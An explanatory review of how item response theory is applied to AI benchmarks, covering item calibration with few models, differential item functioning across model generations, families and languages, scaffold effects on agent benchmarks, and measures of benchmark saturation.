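In the analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, mean accuracy was 0.17, near the lower limit for calibration. On average, about five of the 29 models solved an item, and some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, which the 2PL does not account for. Even if the models' abilities were known and equal, the difficulty estimate for an item with five successes would have a standard error of about half a logit. Sharma and colleagues report that absolute values such as the median difficulty shifted when they restarted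 the estimation from different random values. The same models still ranked at the top, and the order of the hardest and easiest subjects did not change.

Their finding that the test is most precise for models of middling ability needs some caution for the same reason. Precision peaked at an ability of −0.35 and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were, but the location of the peak also shifted between restarts. Also, 29 models are too few to check properly whether a single ability is enough to explain the results. When Sharma and colleagues simulated subject abilities correlated at 0.8, their most sensitive statistical test detected the separate abilities 79% of the time, but at 0.9 it detected them only about a third of the time. In the real data, model rankings were less consistent across subjects than a single ability would predict.

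Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and selecting the most discriminating items makes the problem worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a "correct" answer is a refusal and ability is closer to strictness. The researchers randomly split the models into two halves, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

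| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The losses arise because the items with the highest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated from the first half. Priors that pull extreme values towards the ordinary range remove much of the exaggeration, but about a third of the fitted discrimination on AdvBench still disappeared. Both halves came from the same collection of models, so this loss can occur without any change in how newer models behave.

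Selecting items can still be useful. On three of the eight benchmarks, estimates of the full score that used priors and about ten items chosen adaptively for each model had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight.

### Two proposed repairs

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried to improve the estimates with a different estimator, PSN-IRT. One neural network turns a model's identity into an ability, and a second turns an item's identity into four numbers: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor, and a ceiling for items that even very strong models sometimes miss. The IRT formula combines the ability and the four item numbers into a predicted chance of success, and training adjusts both networks until these predictions match the observed answers.

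Applied to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, the method predicted 80.0% of withheld answers correctly, against 70.7% to 72.1% for four conventional ways of fitting the same four-parameter curve. It also ranked the models in the same order on two separate parts of the test data. The conventional methods were nearly as consistent. Three of the four had a rank correlation of 0.97, which means that one of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

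Better prediction does not solve the shortage of models. Twelve models' right-or-wrong answers to an item can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern, and no estimator can use the answers to tell those items apart. Zhou, Huang and colleagues checked the stability of their item values by retraining on random subsets of the items, and the correlations between the new and original difficulties ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. But the same 12 models answered every time, so the check gives little evidence of how stable the values would be with other models. Adding items also requires retraining the networks.

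*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added uncertainty estimates to the method, using part of the same data. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could then be ranked with more than 95% confidence. This seems to reflect how loosely the fitted network determines its ability values, rather than how similar the models are. The group ranges from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, and with 29,309 items, sampling error in a model's plain accuracy is at most about 0.3 percentage points.

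Choosing items based on such values can work worse than choosing them at random. Mandujano Reyes selected the 1,000 items that seemed most informative and compared the models' accuracy ranking on them with the ability ranking from the full set. The rank correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.89 for 1,000 random items. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties raised the correlation for selected items to 0.87, still no better than random selection. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had found that selected items agreed better with human preferences between models, but Mandujano Reyes could not repeat that comparison because several of the models were no longer in the public rankings.

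Takayama and Shimizu's solution is to collect more information from each answer. For some models, the analyst can see the probability assigned to each option of a multiple-choice question. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%, the analyst can enter 0.4 in the table instead of 0 or 1. The same 2PL curve then describes the expected value of the entry. Such fractional responses vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average, so each model's response provides more information about the item. They can also give finite difficulty estimates for items that no model solves. If 30 models of ability 0 all choose wrongly but give the correct option an average probability of 10%, the Rasch estimate of the item's difficulty is 2.2 instead of infinity.

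In the simulations, adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 models with ordinary ones improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with ordinary responses. The size of this gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which Takayama and Shimizu had to assume. But when they started with 100 models with fractional responses and added models with ordinary ones, weighting both kinds equally, the errors grew at first.

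The method is hardest to apply to the strongest models, because some developers do not reveal option probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single next-word probability that stands for its final answer. Extra precision also does not help with items on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones. When Takayama and Shimizu applied their method to MMLU with 6,544 model entries, 3,697 of the 14,042 items still had an estimated slope of zero. These items had no defined difficulty, because a flat curve has no point at which the chance of success passes one half. They included 667 of the 1,534 items in professional law, but only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics.

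### Calibrating on a thousand models

Paquin and Jain also calibrated all 14,042 MMLU items, using right-or-wrong answers from their 1,000 models and a prior that keeps every slope above zero. Every item received a difficulty, ranging from −5.00 to 7.12. The two studies used different models and scales, so their values are not directly comparable. But they show that even with a very large data set, whether an item receives a difficulty estimate depends partly on the analyst's choices.

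Sampling error was small. Paquin and Jain randomly divided the models into two groups of 500 and calibrated each separately, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. Given the spread of the difficulties, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 in each set, far less than the error from calibrating on 29 models. The choice of response curve mattered more than which models were sampled, since difficulties from the Rasch and 2PL fits correlated at only 0.894.

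A difficulty estimate can be precise but reflect a faulty item rather than a hard question. Other researchers had rechecked 5,984 MMLU items by hand and flagged 374 as faulty. The flagged items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest, because the models consistently failed to give the answers marked as correct, which were probably wrong.

Splitting the models into random halves also makes the calibration look more reliable than it is. In an extreme case, the 1,000 models might be 20 copies of each of 50 originals. Each half would then contain copies of nearly every original, so the two calibrations would agree almost perfectly, even though the data would hold no more information than 50 models would provide. For an item of medium difficulty with a slope of 1, the standard error would be about 0.28, not 0.06. Real variants of a model differ more than copies do,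 so the true standard error lies between these two values. Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe this collection of models.

Difficulty estimates depend on which model families are in the collection, because some items are harder for one family than for another. Of the 1,000 models, 319 belong to the Llama family. Paquin and Jain compared Llama models with models of similar ability from three other families and found moderate or large differential item functioning in 30% of items for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. A collection with fewer Llama models would therefore have produced somewhat different difficulty estimates for many items.

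Two random halves of a set of models have the same mix of families and distribution of abilities, so agreement between them does not show that a later generation would give the same difficulties. The same is true of the random samples of MMLU-Pro models. When Paquin and Jain calibrated the items separately on 99 early models and 606 more recent ones, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832. With sampling error alone, the correlation could have reached 0.967.

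## Do new generations of models find the same questions hard?

Questions that were hard for earlier models are usually still among the harder ones for later models. The main exception so far is competitive programming, where newer models have improved somewhat more on hard problems than their general rise in ability explains.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks, using public results from more than 4,000 models on each. They sorted each benchmark's items into ten bins from easiest to hardest, then tested Qwen3 models, whose results had not been used to estimate the difficulties. Accuracy was lower in harder bins, so the broad order of difficulty held for the new models.

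However, an average over a bin can hide changes in individual items. MMLU item difficulties estimated from early models correlated less with those estimated from recent models than sampling error alone would explain, which suggests that the difficulty of some items changed.

### Testing whether an item's curve has moved

Analysts check whether an item's curve has changed by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when models of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving the item. The groups might be older and newer models, or models from two developers. DIF is uniform if one group has the same advantage, in logits, at every ability, as if the item had a different difficulty b for each group. It is non-uniform if the advantage varies with ability, as when the slopes differ.

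Mantel–Haenszel is a common test for DIF. The analyst sorts the models into bands of similar ability, compares the two groups' odds of solving the item within each band, and takes a weighted average of the odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no DIF. The table gives made-up results for 80 models on two items. Most of the older models are in the lower band, and most of the newer ones are in the higher band.

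| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, lower band | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Newer models, lower band | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Older models, higher band | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Newer models, higher band | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Facility, older models | 30% | 30% |
| Facility, newer models | 50% | 70% |
| Odds ratio in each band | 1 | 2.67 |

Newer models answer both items correctly more often than older models do. On item X, older and newer models in the same ability band do equally well, so the newer models' higher ability explains the whole increase. On item Y, newer models have 2.67 times the odds of answering correctly compared with older models in the same band, so the item is about one logit easier for them even after accounting for their higher ability.

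This test estimates ability from the other items, so it measures DIF only relative to them and can't detect a change that affects every item equally.

A DIF result can also mean that the analyst matched models on the wrong ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, the test of refusing harmful requests. On a few items, the two developers' models had different pass rates even when their overall tendency to refuse was the same. Most of these differences disappeared when models were matched on narrower scores, such as refusals of direct requests or of requests for copyrighted text. The items probably drew on several abilities that the overall score combined, although real differences between developers remain possible.

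### Why gains appear to move towards harder tasks

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of whether difficulty has changed between generations. It starts with data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. The data cover about 33 models up to November 2025, with tasks grouped by how long a human expert needs, a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models.

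Meng and colleagues divided the models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which they treat as the first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how fast success rates rose in each period, in percentage points a year. The last column shows the rise that a Rasch model predicts when task difficulties are fixed and only ability grows.

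| Time a human expert needs | Before September 2024 | After | After, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest progress moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of up to an hour, and progress on the longest tasks went from almost nothing to 21 points a year. Much of this change would be expected even if newer models had no special strength in long tasks. The Rasch model, which allows for no such strength, also predicts the fastest progress on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and it predicts well over half of the rise on tasks longer than four hours.

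This happens because response curves are S-shaped. If ability grows by g logits a year, the chance of success P on a task rises at a rate of g × P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half and close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. Suppose ability grows by 1.5 logits a year and three tasks have difficulties of 0, 3 and 6 logits. When ability is 0, the chance of success is rising by 37.5 percentage points a year on the easiest task, 6.8 on the middle one and 0.4 on the hardest. Two years later ability is 3, and the rates are 6.8, 37.5 and 6.8. After another two years they are 0.4, 6.8 and 37.5. The fastest gains have moved from the easiest task to the hardest, although the tasks' difficulties and the growth rate of ability have stayed the same.

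Meng and colleagues concentrate on the tasks over four hours, where observed progress was 8 points a year faster than the Rasch prediction. The largest error is in the 1-to-4-minute band, where progress was 14 points slower than predicted. Both errors are in the direction that a real shift towards harder tasks would produce, so METR's data are consistent with such a shift. The data don't show whether any such shift came from the models or from their scaffolds.

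### A test on programming problems

To remove scaffolds from the comparison, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, where models write a program directly from the problem statement. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which people had already labelled easy (322), medium (383) or hard (350). Only 14 of the models date from before September 2024.

Meng and colleagues first estimated each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems alone, then held it fixed. If hard problems had counted towards ability, a newer model that did unusually well on them would have received a higher θ, which would have hidden much of the effect. In a simulation with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits, a method that estimated ability from all the problems and then looked for unexplained successes recovered only 0.016.

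Second, they fitted this equation to the hard problems:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = aθ + c + δ × new

Here c is a constant for each problem that accounts for its difficulty, and "new" is 1 for models from September 2024 onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The discrimination a is the same for all hard problems. The quantity of interest is δ, the newer models' advantage on hard problems, in logits, beyond what their results on easier problems predict.

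Third, they fixed a at several values instead of estimating it, and recorded δ for each. When a was 1.00, meaning that hard problems discriminate as well as the others, δ was 0.45, or 0.40 after correcting for a small bias in the method. A gain of 0.40 logits raises a success rate from 18% to about 25%.

Fixing a is necessary because the data can't separate it from δ. The results imply that newer models have an advantage of roughly 2 logits on easy and medium problems and 2.4 on hard ones. If a is 1.0, greater ability accounts for 2 of the 2.4 logits and δ is 0.4. If a is 1.2, ability accounts for all 2.4 (1.2 × 2) and δ is zero. Only differences among models of the same generation could distinguish these explanations, and they provide little information here. When Meng and colleagues tried a free 2PL fit, which estimates a and δ together, even the sign of δ depended on the starting values.

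The conclusion therefore depends on a, which measures how well hard problems discriminate between models. The estimated gain grows to 0.74 logits if a is 0.83 and disappears if a is about 1.22. Meng and colleagues call 1.00 a conservative choice because they estimated a at 0.83. But their method also returned 0.83 in a simulation where the true value was 1.0, so 1.00 may be realistic rather than especially cautious.

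To measure uncertainty, they drew a new sample from the data and refitted the equation 1,500 times. The resulting interval shows how much the gain might vary with other problems when they resampled problems, and with other developers when they resampled model families (all the models from one developer).

| Unit resampled | Number of units | 95% interval for δ when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1,055 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
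| Contest | about 100 | 0.11 to 0.70 |
| Model | 66 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Model family | 11 | −0.25 to 0.73 (without the bias correction) |

The family-level interval includes zero, partly because there are only 11 families and partly because the gain depends heavily on one of them. Without OpenAI's 18 models, the uncorrected gain falls from 0.45 to 0.15. Leaving out any other single family gives a gain between 0.44 and 0.55.

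Comparing older and newer models within the same family is somewhat more informative. Four families have models on both sides of the September 2024 cutoff, and together they show a gain of 0.52 logits (interval 0.21 to 0.76). Without OpenAI, the gain is 0.19 logits, and the interval (−0.10 to 0.51) includes zero. There is good evidence that the newer models in this collection, taken together, improved more on hard problems than on easier ones, but much weaker evidence that every developer's models did.

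The estimated gain also varies with the problems and method used. Before the bias correction, it is 0.72 logits with ability estimated from easy problems alone and 0.32 with ability estimated from medium problems alone. It is 0.79 logits on problems from the contest site Codeforces and 0.30 on those from AtCoder. A Mantel–Haenszel comparison, which does not require a logistic curve, gives an odds ratio of 1.84, or 0.61 logits, but it can only use the lower ability bands, where older and newer models overlap.

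Most older models had ten attempts at each problem and most newer ones had one, so the main analysis gives more weight to results based on more attempts. With equal weights, δ falls to −0.05, which appears to contradict the main result. But when Meng and colleagues simulated data with a true gain of 0.45, the equal-weight method returned −0.09, so it would have missed a gain of that size.

Extra attempts don't explain the newer models' lead either. Older models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt and 7.0% within ten attempts, while newer models solved 27.6% on a single attempt. Most of that lead comes from the general rise in ability. The rest could come from reasoning training, larger models or more computation per answer, which all changed at about the same time.

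### Why agent benchmarks cannot settle the question

Meng and colleagues found extra gains on hard tasks of 9.0 points a year on METR's data and 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified (the latter not statistically significant), but could not attribute them to the models. In both datasets, newer models nearly always run in newer scaffolds, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the effects of the two using the scores. When the researchers restricted METR's longest tasks to a single scaffold used in both periods, only one newer model remained, and it was not a reasoning model.

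A scaffold that helped equally on every task would do little harm to the test, because it would only raise the estimated ability. Scaffolds are a problem if they help more on hard tasks or with stronger models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found evidence of both on GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. Changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus by as much as 28 percentage points on tasks of the second difficulty level. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. Better scaffolds could therefore produce the same extra gain on hard tasks as a change in the models.

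Bulut modelled each run's ability on SWE-bench Verified as the sum of a model part, a scaffold part and a part specific to the pair. Across all 166 runs, models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the division between models and scaffolds depended mostly on the prior. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds were crossed, models accounted for 81%, scaffolds for 14% and pairs for 5%. These estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 54% to 93% for the models' share.

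Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working in a computer terminal, is better suited to this because its creators ran every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used all the benchmark's results, including those from other scaffolds, to separate model ability from scaffold ability. Its estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with those from Terminus 2 alone. Some of this agreement was inevitable, since the average model had results in only three scaffolds and Terminus 2 was one of them.

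Both methods separate a model's overall ability from its scaffold's, but they give each task a single difficulty for all runs. They therefore assume, rather than test, that difficulty has not changed between generations. Running older models in current scaffolds would test this directly, but developers have withdrawn many of those models.

### Changes that are not shared by a whole generation

If a new version of a model were simply more able than the old one, it would be at least as likely to answer each question correctly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested this by asking four small models the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, and was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably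 worse on 12.7%.

Chance explains some of these changes. Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels to estimate how many questions would appear to get worse by chance. The actual number was higher than chance would normally produce for Llama, but not for Qwen. The changes also had little in common between the two families. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, and the changes on individual questions correlated at only 0.11. Much of the change was therefore specific to each update, and there is little sign that the same questions became harder or easier for a whole generation.

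Differences between families are more consistent. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five benchmarks. They allowed for many separate abilities so that a family's strength in a subject would be less likely to count as DIF. They also split the models into two halves with no uploader in common. The patterns of which items favoured which family correlated between the halves at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark.

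Zheng and Yang then rescored the models using the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed, but close comparisons often did. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of model pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 18.5% with random subsets of the same size and composition. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern, but WinoGrande, which tests whether models can work out what a pronoun refers to, did not. A change in the mix of families from one generation to the next can therefore shift item statistics even if each family's own strengths stay the same.

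### When the wording changes instead of the models

A related test keeps the models the same and translates the questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 open models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same MMLU questions in seven, then calibrated the items separately in each language.

Difficulty carried over between languages much better than discrimination did. With the 2PL, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for the difficulty of the mathematics problems and 0.10 for their discrimination, and for MMLU it was 0.47 and about 0.10. Sampling error alone does not explain the low correlations for discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into random halves and calibrated the mathematics problems on each half in the same language, the two sets of discriminations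 correlated at 0.61.

Even difficulty changed between languages for many individual items. To test for differential item functioning (DIF), Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the steadiest difficulty ranks to put English and each other language on a common scale. On average across languages, 48% of the remaining mathematics problems and 32% of the remaining MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. The average shift, up or down, was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 on MMLU, though estimation error must account for part of both figures.

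These shifts affect anyone who shortens a benchmark by keeping its most informative items. Dhar and colleagues calibrated MMLU items in one language, chose half of them, and used that half to rank new models in another language. The median rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.88 when they chose items with the Rasch model and 0.78 with the 2PL, which also accounts for discrimination. In mathematics, the choice between the two made almost no difference, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. All the models ranked had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

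## Why does a benchmark stop separating the best models?

A benchmark stops separating the best models when nearly every item is either too easy or too hard for all of them. Only items that some of these models solve and others fail can produce a gap between their scores. An item's curve, which gives the chance of solving it at each level of ability, can stay the same while this happens, because improving models move along the curve.

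### How item curves add up to a score

A model's expected number of correct answers is the sum of its chances of answering each item correctly. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) gives the example of a four-item test on which a test-taker of ability 1 has chances of 73%, 57%, 69% and 62%. Test-takers of that ability would therefore average about 2.6 correct answers out of four, or 65%. The test characteristic curve shows this expected score at every ability.

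Like the curve of a single item, this curve does not depend on which models take the test. The spread of scores on a leaderboard does, because it depends on how steep the curve is at those models' abilities. The curve is steep at abilities close to the difficulties of many items.

The table compares two hypothetical tests whose items all have a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing floor. Every item on the narrow test has a difficulty of 0, while the difficulties on the wide test are spread evenly from −3 to 3. For pairs of models half a unit apart in ability, the table shows the gap in expected score, and that gap divided by its standard error if each test has 1,000 items.

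| Abilities of the two models | Narrow test, gap in points | Narrow test, gap in standard errors | Wide test, gap in points | Wide test, gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 and −2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 17.9 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 3 and 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The narrow test separates middling models much better than the wide test does, but it separates strong models much worse. On either test, scores can rise by at most 100 percentage points across the whole ability scale. Between abilities −1 and 1, they rise by 64 points on the narrow test and 32 on the wide test, which leaves the wide test more points to separate models outside that range.

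The standard errors matter because measurement error shrinks along with the gap near the ceiling, where a model's answers vary little. From the second row to the third, the gap on the narrow test falls to about a seventh of its size in points, but only to about a third in standard errors. With 1,000 items, an evaluator could still tell the models at 2 and 2.5 apart, but with 100 items the gap between them would be less than one standard error.

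A test with highly discriminating items can still stop separating the best models. Baker describes five items that all have a difficulty of 1 and discriminations of 1.6 or 1.9. The expected score on them is nearly zero up to an ability of −1 and close to the maximum beyond 2.5. More discriminating items separate models better, but over a narrower range of abilities, so a benchmark made of them would stay uninformative for longer at first and then go from hard to solved quickly.

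### Ceilings, floors and plateaus

A ceiling effect occurs when test-takers are so able that further gains hardly change their scores. On the item response theory (IRT) curves in common use, the expected score approaches 100% but never reaches it, so each additional unit of ability near the top adds fewer points than the one before. A perfect observed score therefore puts a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit, which makes it weak evidence of how able the model is.

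A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, and guessing makes it worse. If items have guessing floors, meaning minimum probabilities of a correct answer, the expected score of very weak models approaches the sum of those floors instead of zero. In one of Baker's exercises, the floors of five multiple-choice items add up to 1.2, or 24% of the maximum score, and the expected score changes very little between abilities −3 and 0.

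Guessing also makes it harder to separate models near the floor of a benchmark than near the ceiling. Suppose every item in the narrow test has a guessing floor of 0.25. Models at −2.5 and −2 then score 1.8 points apart, as do models at 2 and 2.5. But luck affects the weak models' scores much more, so with 1,000 items the gap is 0.9 standard errors for the weak pair and 2.6 for the strong pair. A very hard multiple-choice benchmark can therefore fail to separate today's models even if it has many items and will separate later models well.

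Models can also bunch together in the middle of the scale. Baker notes that a test characteristic curve sometimes has a small plateau before it rises again. For example, half of a benchmark's items might have a difficulty of 0 and the other half a difficulty of 6, all with a discrimination of 1.5. A model of ability 2.5 would score 49% and a model of ability 3.5 would score 51%, because both solve nearly all the easy items and almost none of the hard ones. Progress would seem to have stopped, but the score would rise by 18 percentage points between abilities 5.5 and 6.5.

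### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers had long described benchmarks as saturated without agreeing on what this meant. Some meant that models had reached human performance, others that scores were close to a fixed maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable discriminative power among the best models. Their definition has two conditions:

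- the scores of the top models are statistically alike
- the top score is approaching the highest score that seems attainable on the benchmark

If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as it would on the benchmark described above, with its easy and very hard items. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give an example in conference slides of the same title: the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

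The definition leaves out human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because a benchmark can still separate models that have all passed the human level. Under this definition, a saturated benchmark isn't necessarily flawed. If its items are sound and cover the task well, scores may bunch near 100% because the best models can do the task.

The second condition is hard to check because the highest attainable score may be well below 100%. Errors in the answer key can lower it, as can tasks with no single correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt can resolve. A complete arithmetic problem has a ceiling of 1, while a request for a story has a lower one because the right output depends on the reader's taste,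 which the prompt does not contain.

Majumdar applied Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated. The more ambiguous question-answering benchmarks, such as Natural Questions and QuAC, were also saturated well short of a perfect score.

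A lower ceiling for ambiguous tasks would make scores bunch like this, but so would models that had stopped improving at writing. Many writing tests also rely on judges' ratings, but the measure's formula for sampling error applies to percentages of correct answers.

### Turning saturation into a number

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They take the score of the best model, s₁, and that of the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap between them by its approximate standard error:

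R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

Index = exp(−R²)

The scores are proportions between 0 and 1. When the gap is small relative to its standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Saturation counts as very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

The term n_eff is the effective number of items. The usual formula uses n, the actual number, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n so that the result does not depend too strongly on test size. A benchmark with 1,000 items therefore counts as if it had about 32.

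Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on 1,000 items. The sum in the numerator is 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.179. Dividing by 31.6, the square root of 1,000, and then taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. R is then 0.04 / 0.075 = 0.53, and the index is exp(−0.28), or about 0.75, which is high saturation. Dividing by the full 1,000 items instead gives a standard error of 1.3 points, an R of 2.99 and an index of about 0.0001, which is very low saturation.

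The index can rise even when the items and the differences between models stay the same. Suppose five models with evenly spaced abilities, the best one unit above the worst, take a 1,000-item version of the narrow test. The index is below 0.001 if their abilities run from 0 to 1, 0.47 if they run from 2 to 3, and 0.84 if they run from 3 to 4.

The next table shows five real cases from Akhtar and colleagues. LiveBench is a general test whose creators regularly add new questions. The last column gives the index recalculated with the full number of items.

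| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | R | Index | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

The top five scores on MATH-500 ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, so the benchmark meets both conditions for saturation. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, even though the best models scored only about 79% on it, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation.

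A high index value may mean that a benchmark is saturated or that progress on it has temporarily stalled. The index can't distinguish the two because its formula has no term for the distance between the best score and the highest attainable score. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest attainable score, so the best model always matches it. The index therefore measures whether the leading models' scores are close together, which is true in both cases.

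### Results for sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 benchmarks, mainly from 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They included only text-based benchmarks with usable leaderboards, and those from the developers' reports had to appear at least five times. They added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size and format, and whether its test questions were public.

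Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more. A high index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, so the safest reading is that the leading models had very similar scores on nearly half the benchmarks. The leaderboards date from a time when the top models included GPT-5 and Grok 4. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the low index for Humanity's Last Exam describes that earlier group.

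Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks up to 24 months old and 54.5% of those over 60 months old. The mean index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant on its own.

Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the index from all the main properties at once. Age and number of items had the most consistent effects, as older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The regression accounted for about 88% of the variation in the index, but only among the 60 benchmarks used to fit it. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, a regression can fit well and still predict poorly for new benchmarks.

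The study attributes the effect of age to exposure, meaning that developers optimize repeatedly for a fixed test and its questions end up in training data. Both may well happen, but the effect would also appear if models simply became too capable for the items to challenge them, as in the narrow test example. The study observed each benchmark only once, so it can't separate these explanations.

The choice of benchmarks may also have weakened the trend. Developers tend to drop tests that no longer distinguish their models, and a benchmark that had saturated and disappeared from reports before 2022 was unlikely to be in the sample.

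Several other properties seemed to matter less than many researchers had expected:

| Comparison | Result | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Private or public test questions | Similar saturation | Very weak, with only 4 private benchmarks |
| Open-ended or closed answers | Similar saturation | Moderate, with 31 and 28 benchmarks of similar age |
| Multilingual or English-only | English-only more saturated | Weak, because the 44 English-only benchmarks were 16 months older on average |
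| Written from templates or not | No significant difference | Weak, with only 14 templated benchmarks |
| Expert-written or crowdsourced | Expert-written less saturated | Suggestive, because the crowdsourced ones were older |

The result for private tests has attracted particular attention because keeping questions secret is a common way to stop models from seeing them in advance. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list it under "myth busting" and state that private test sets have no protective effect, but four private benchmarks are too few to support so firm a conclusion. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. If privacy made no difference, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6.5% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a simple comparison of the counts would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance.

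The classification was also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, counted eight private benchmarks instead of four. The study provides almost no evidence in either direction about private tests.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation rates between multiple-choice benchmarks and benchmarks of similar age that require written answers. People often expect written-answer benchmarks to last longer, because models can't guess or eliminate options, and a moderate advantage remains possible. With groups of this size, the rates would have had to differ by about 26 percentage points to be statistically significant.

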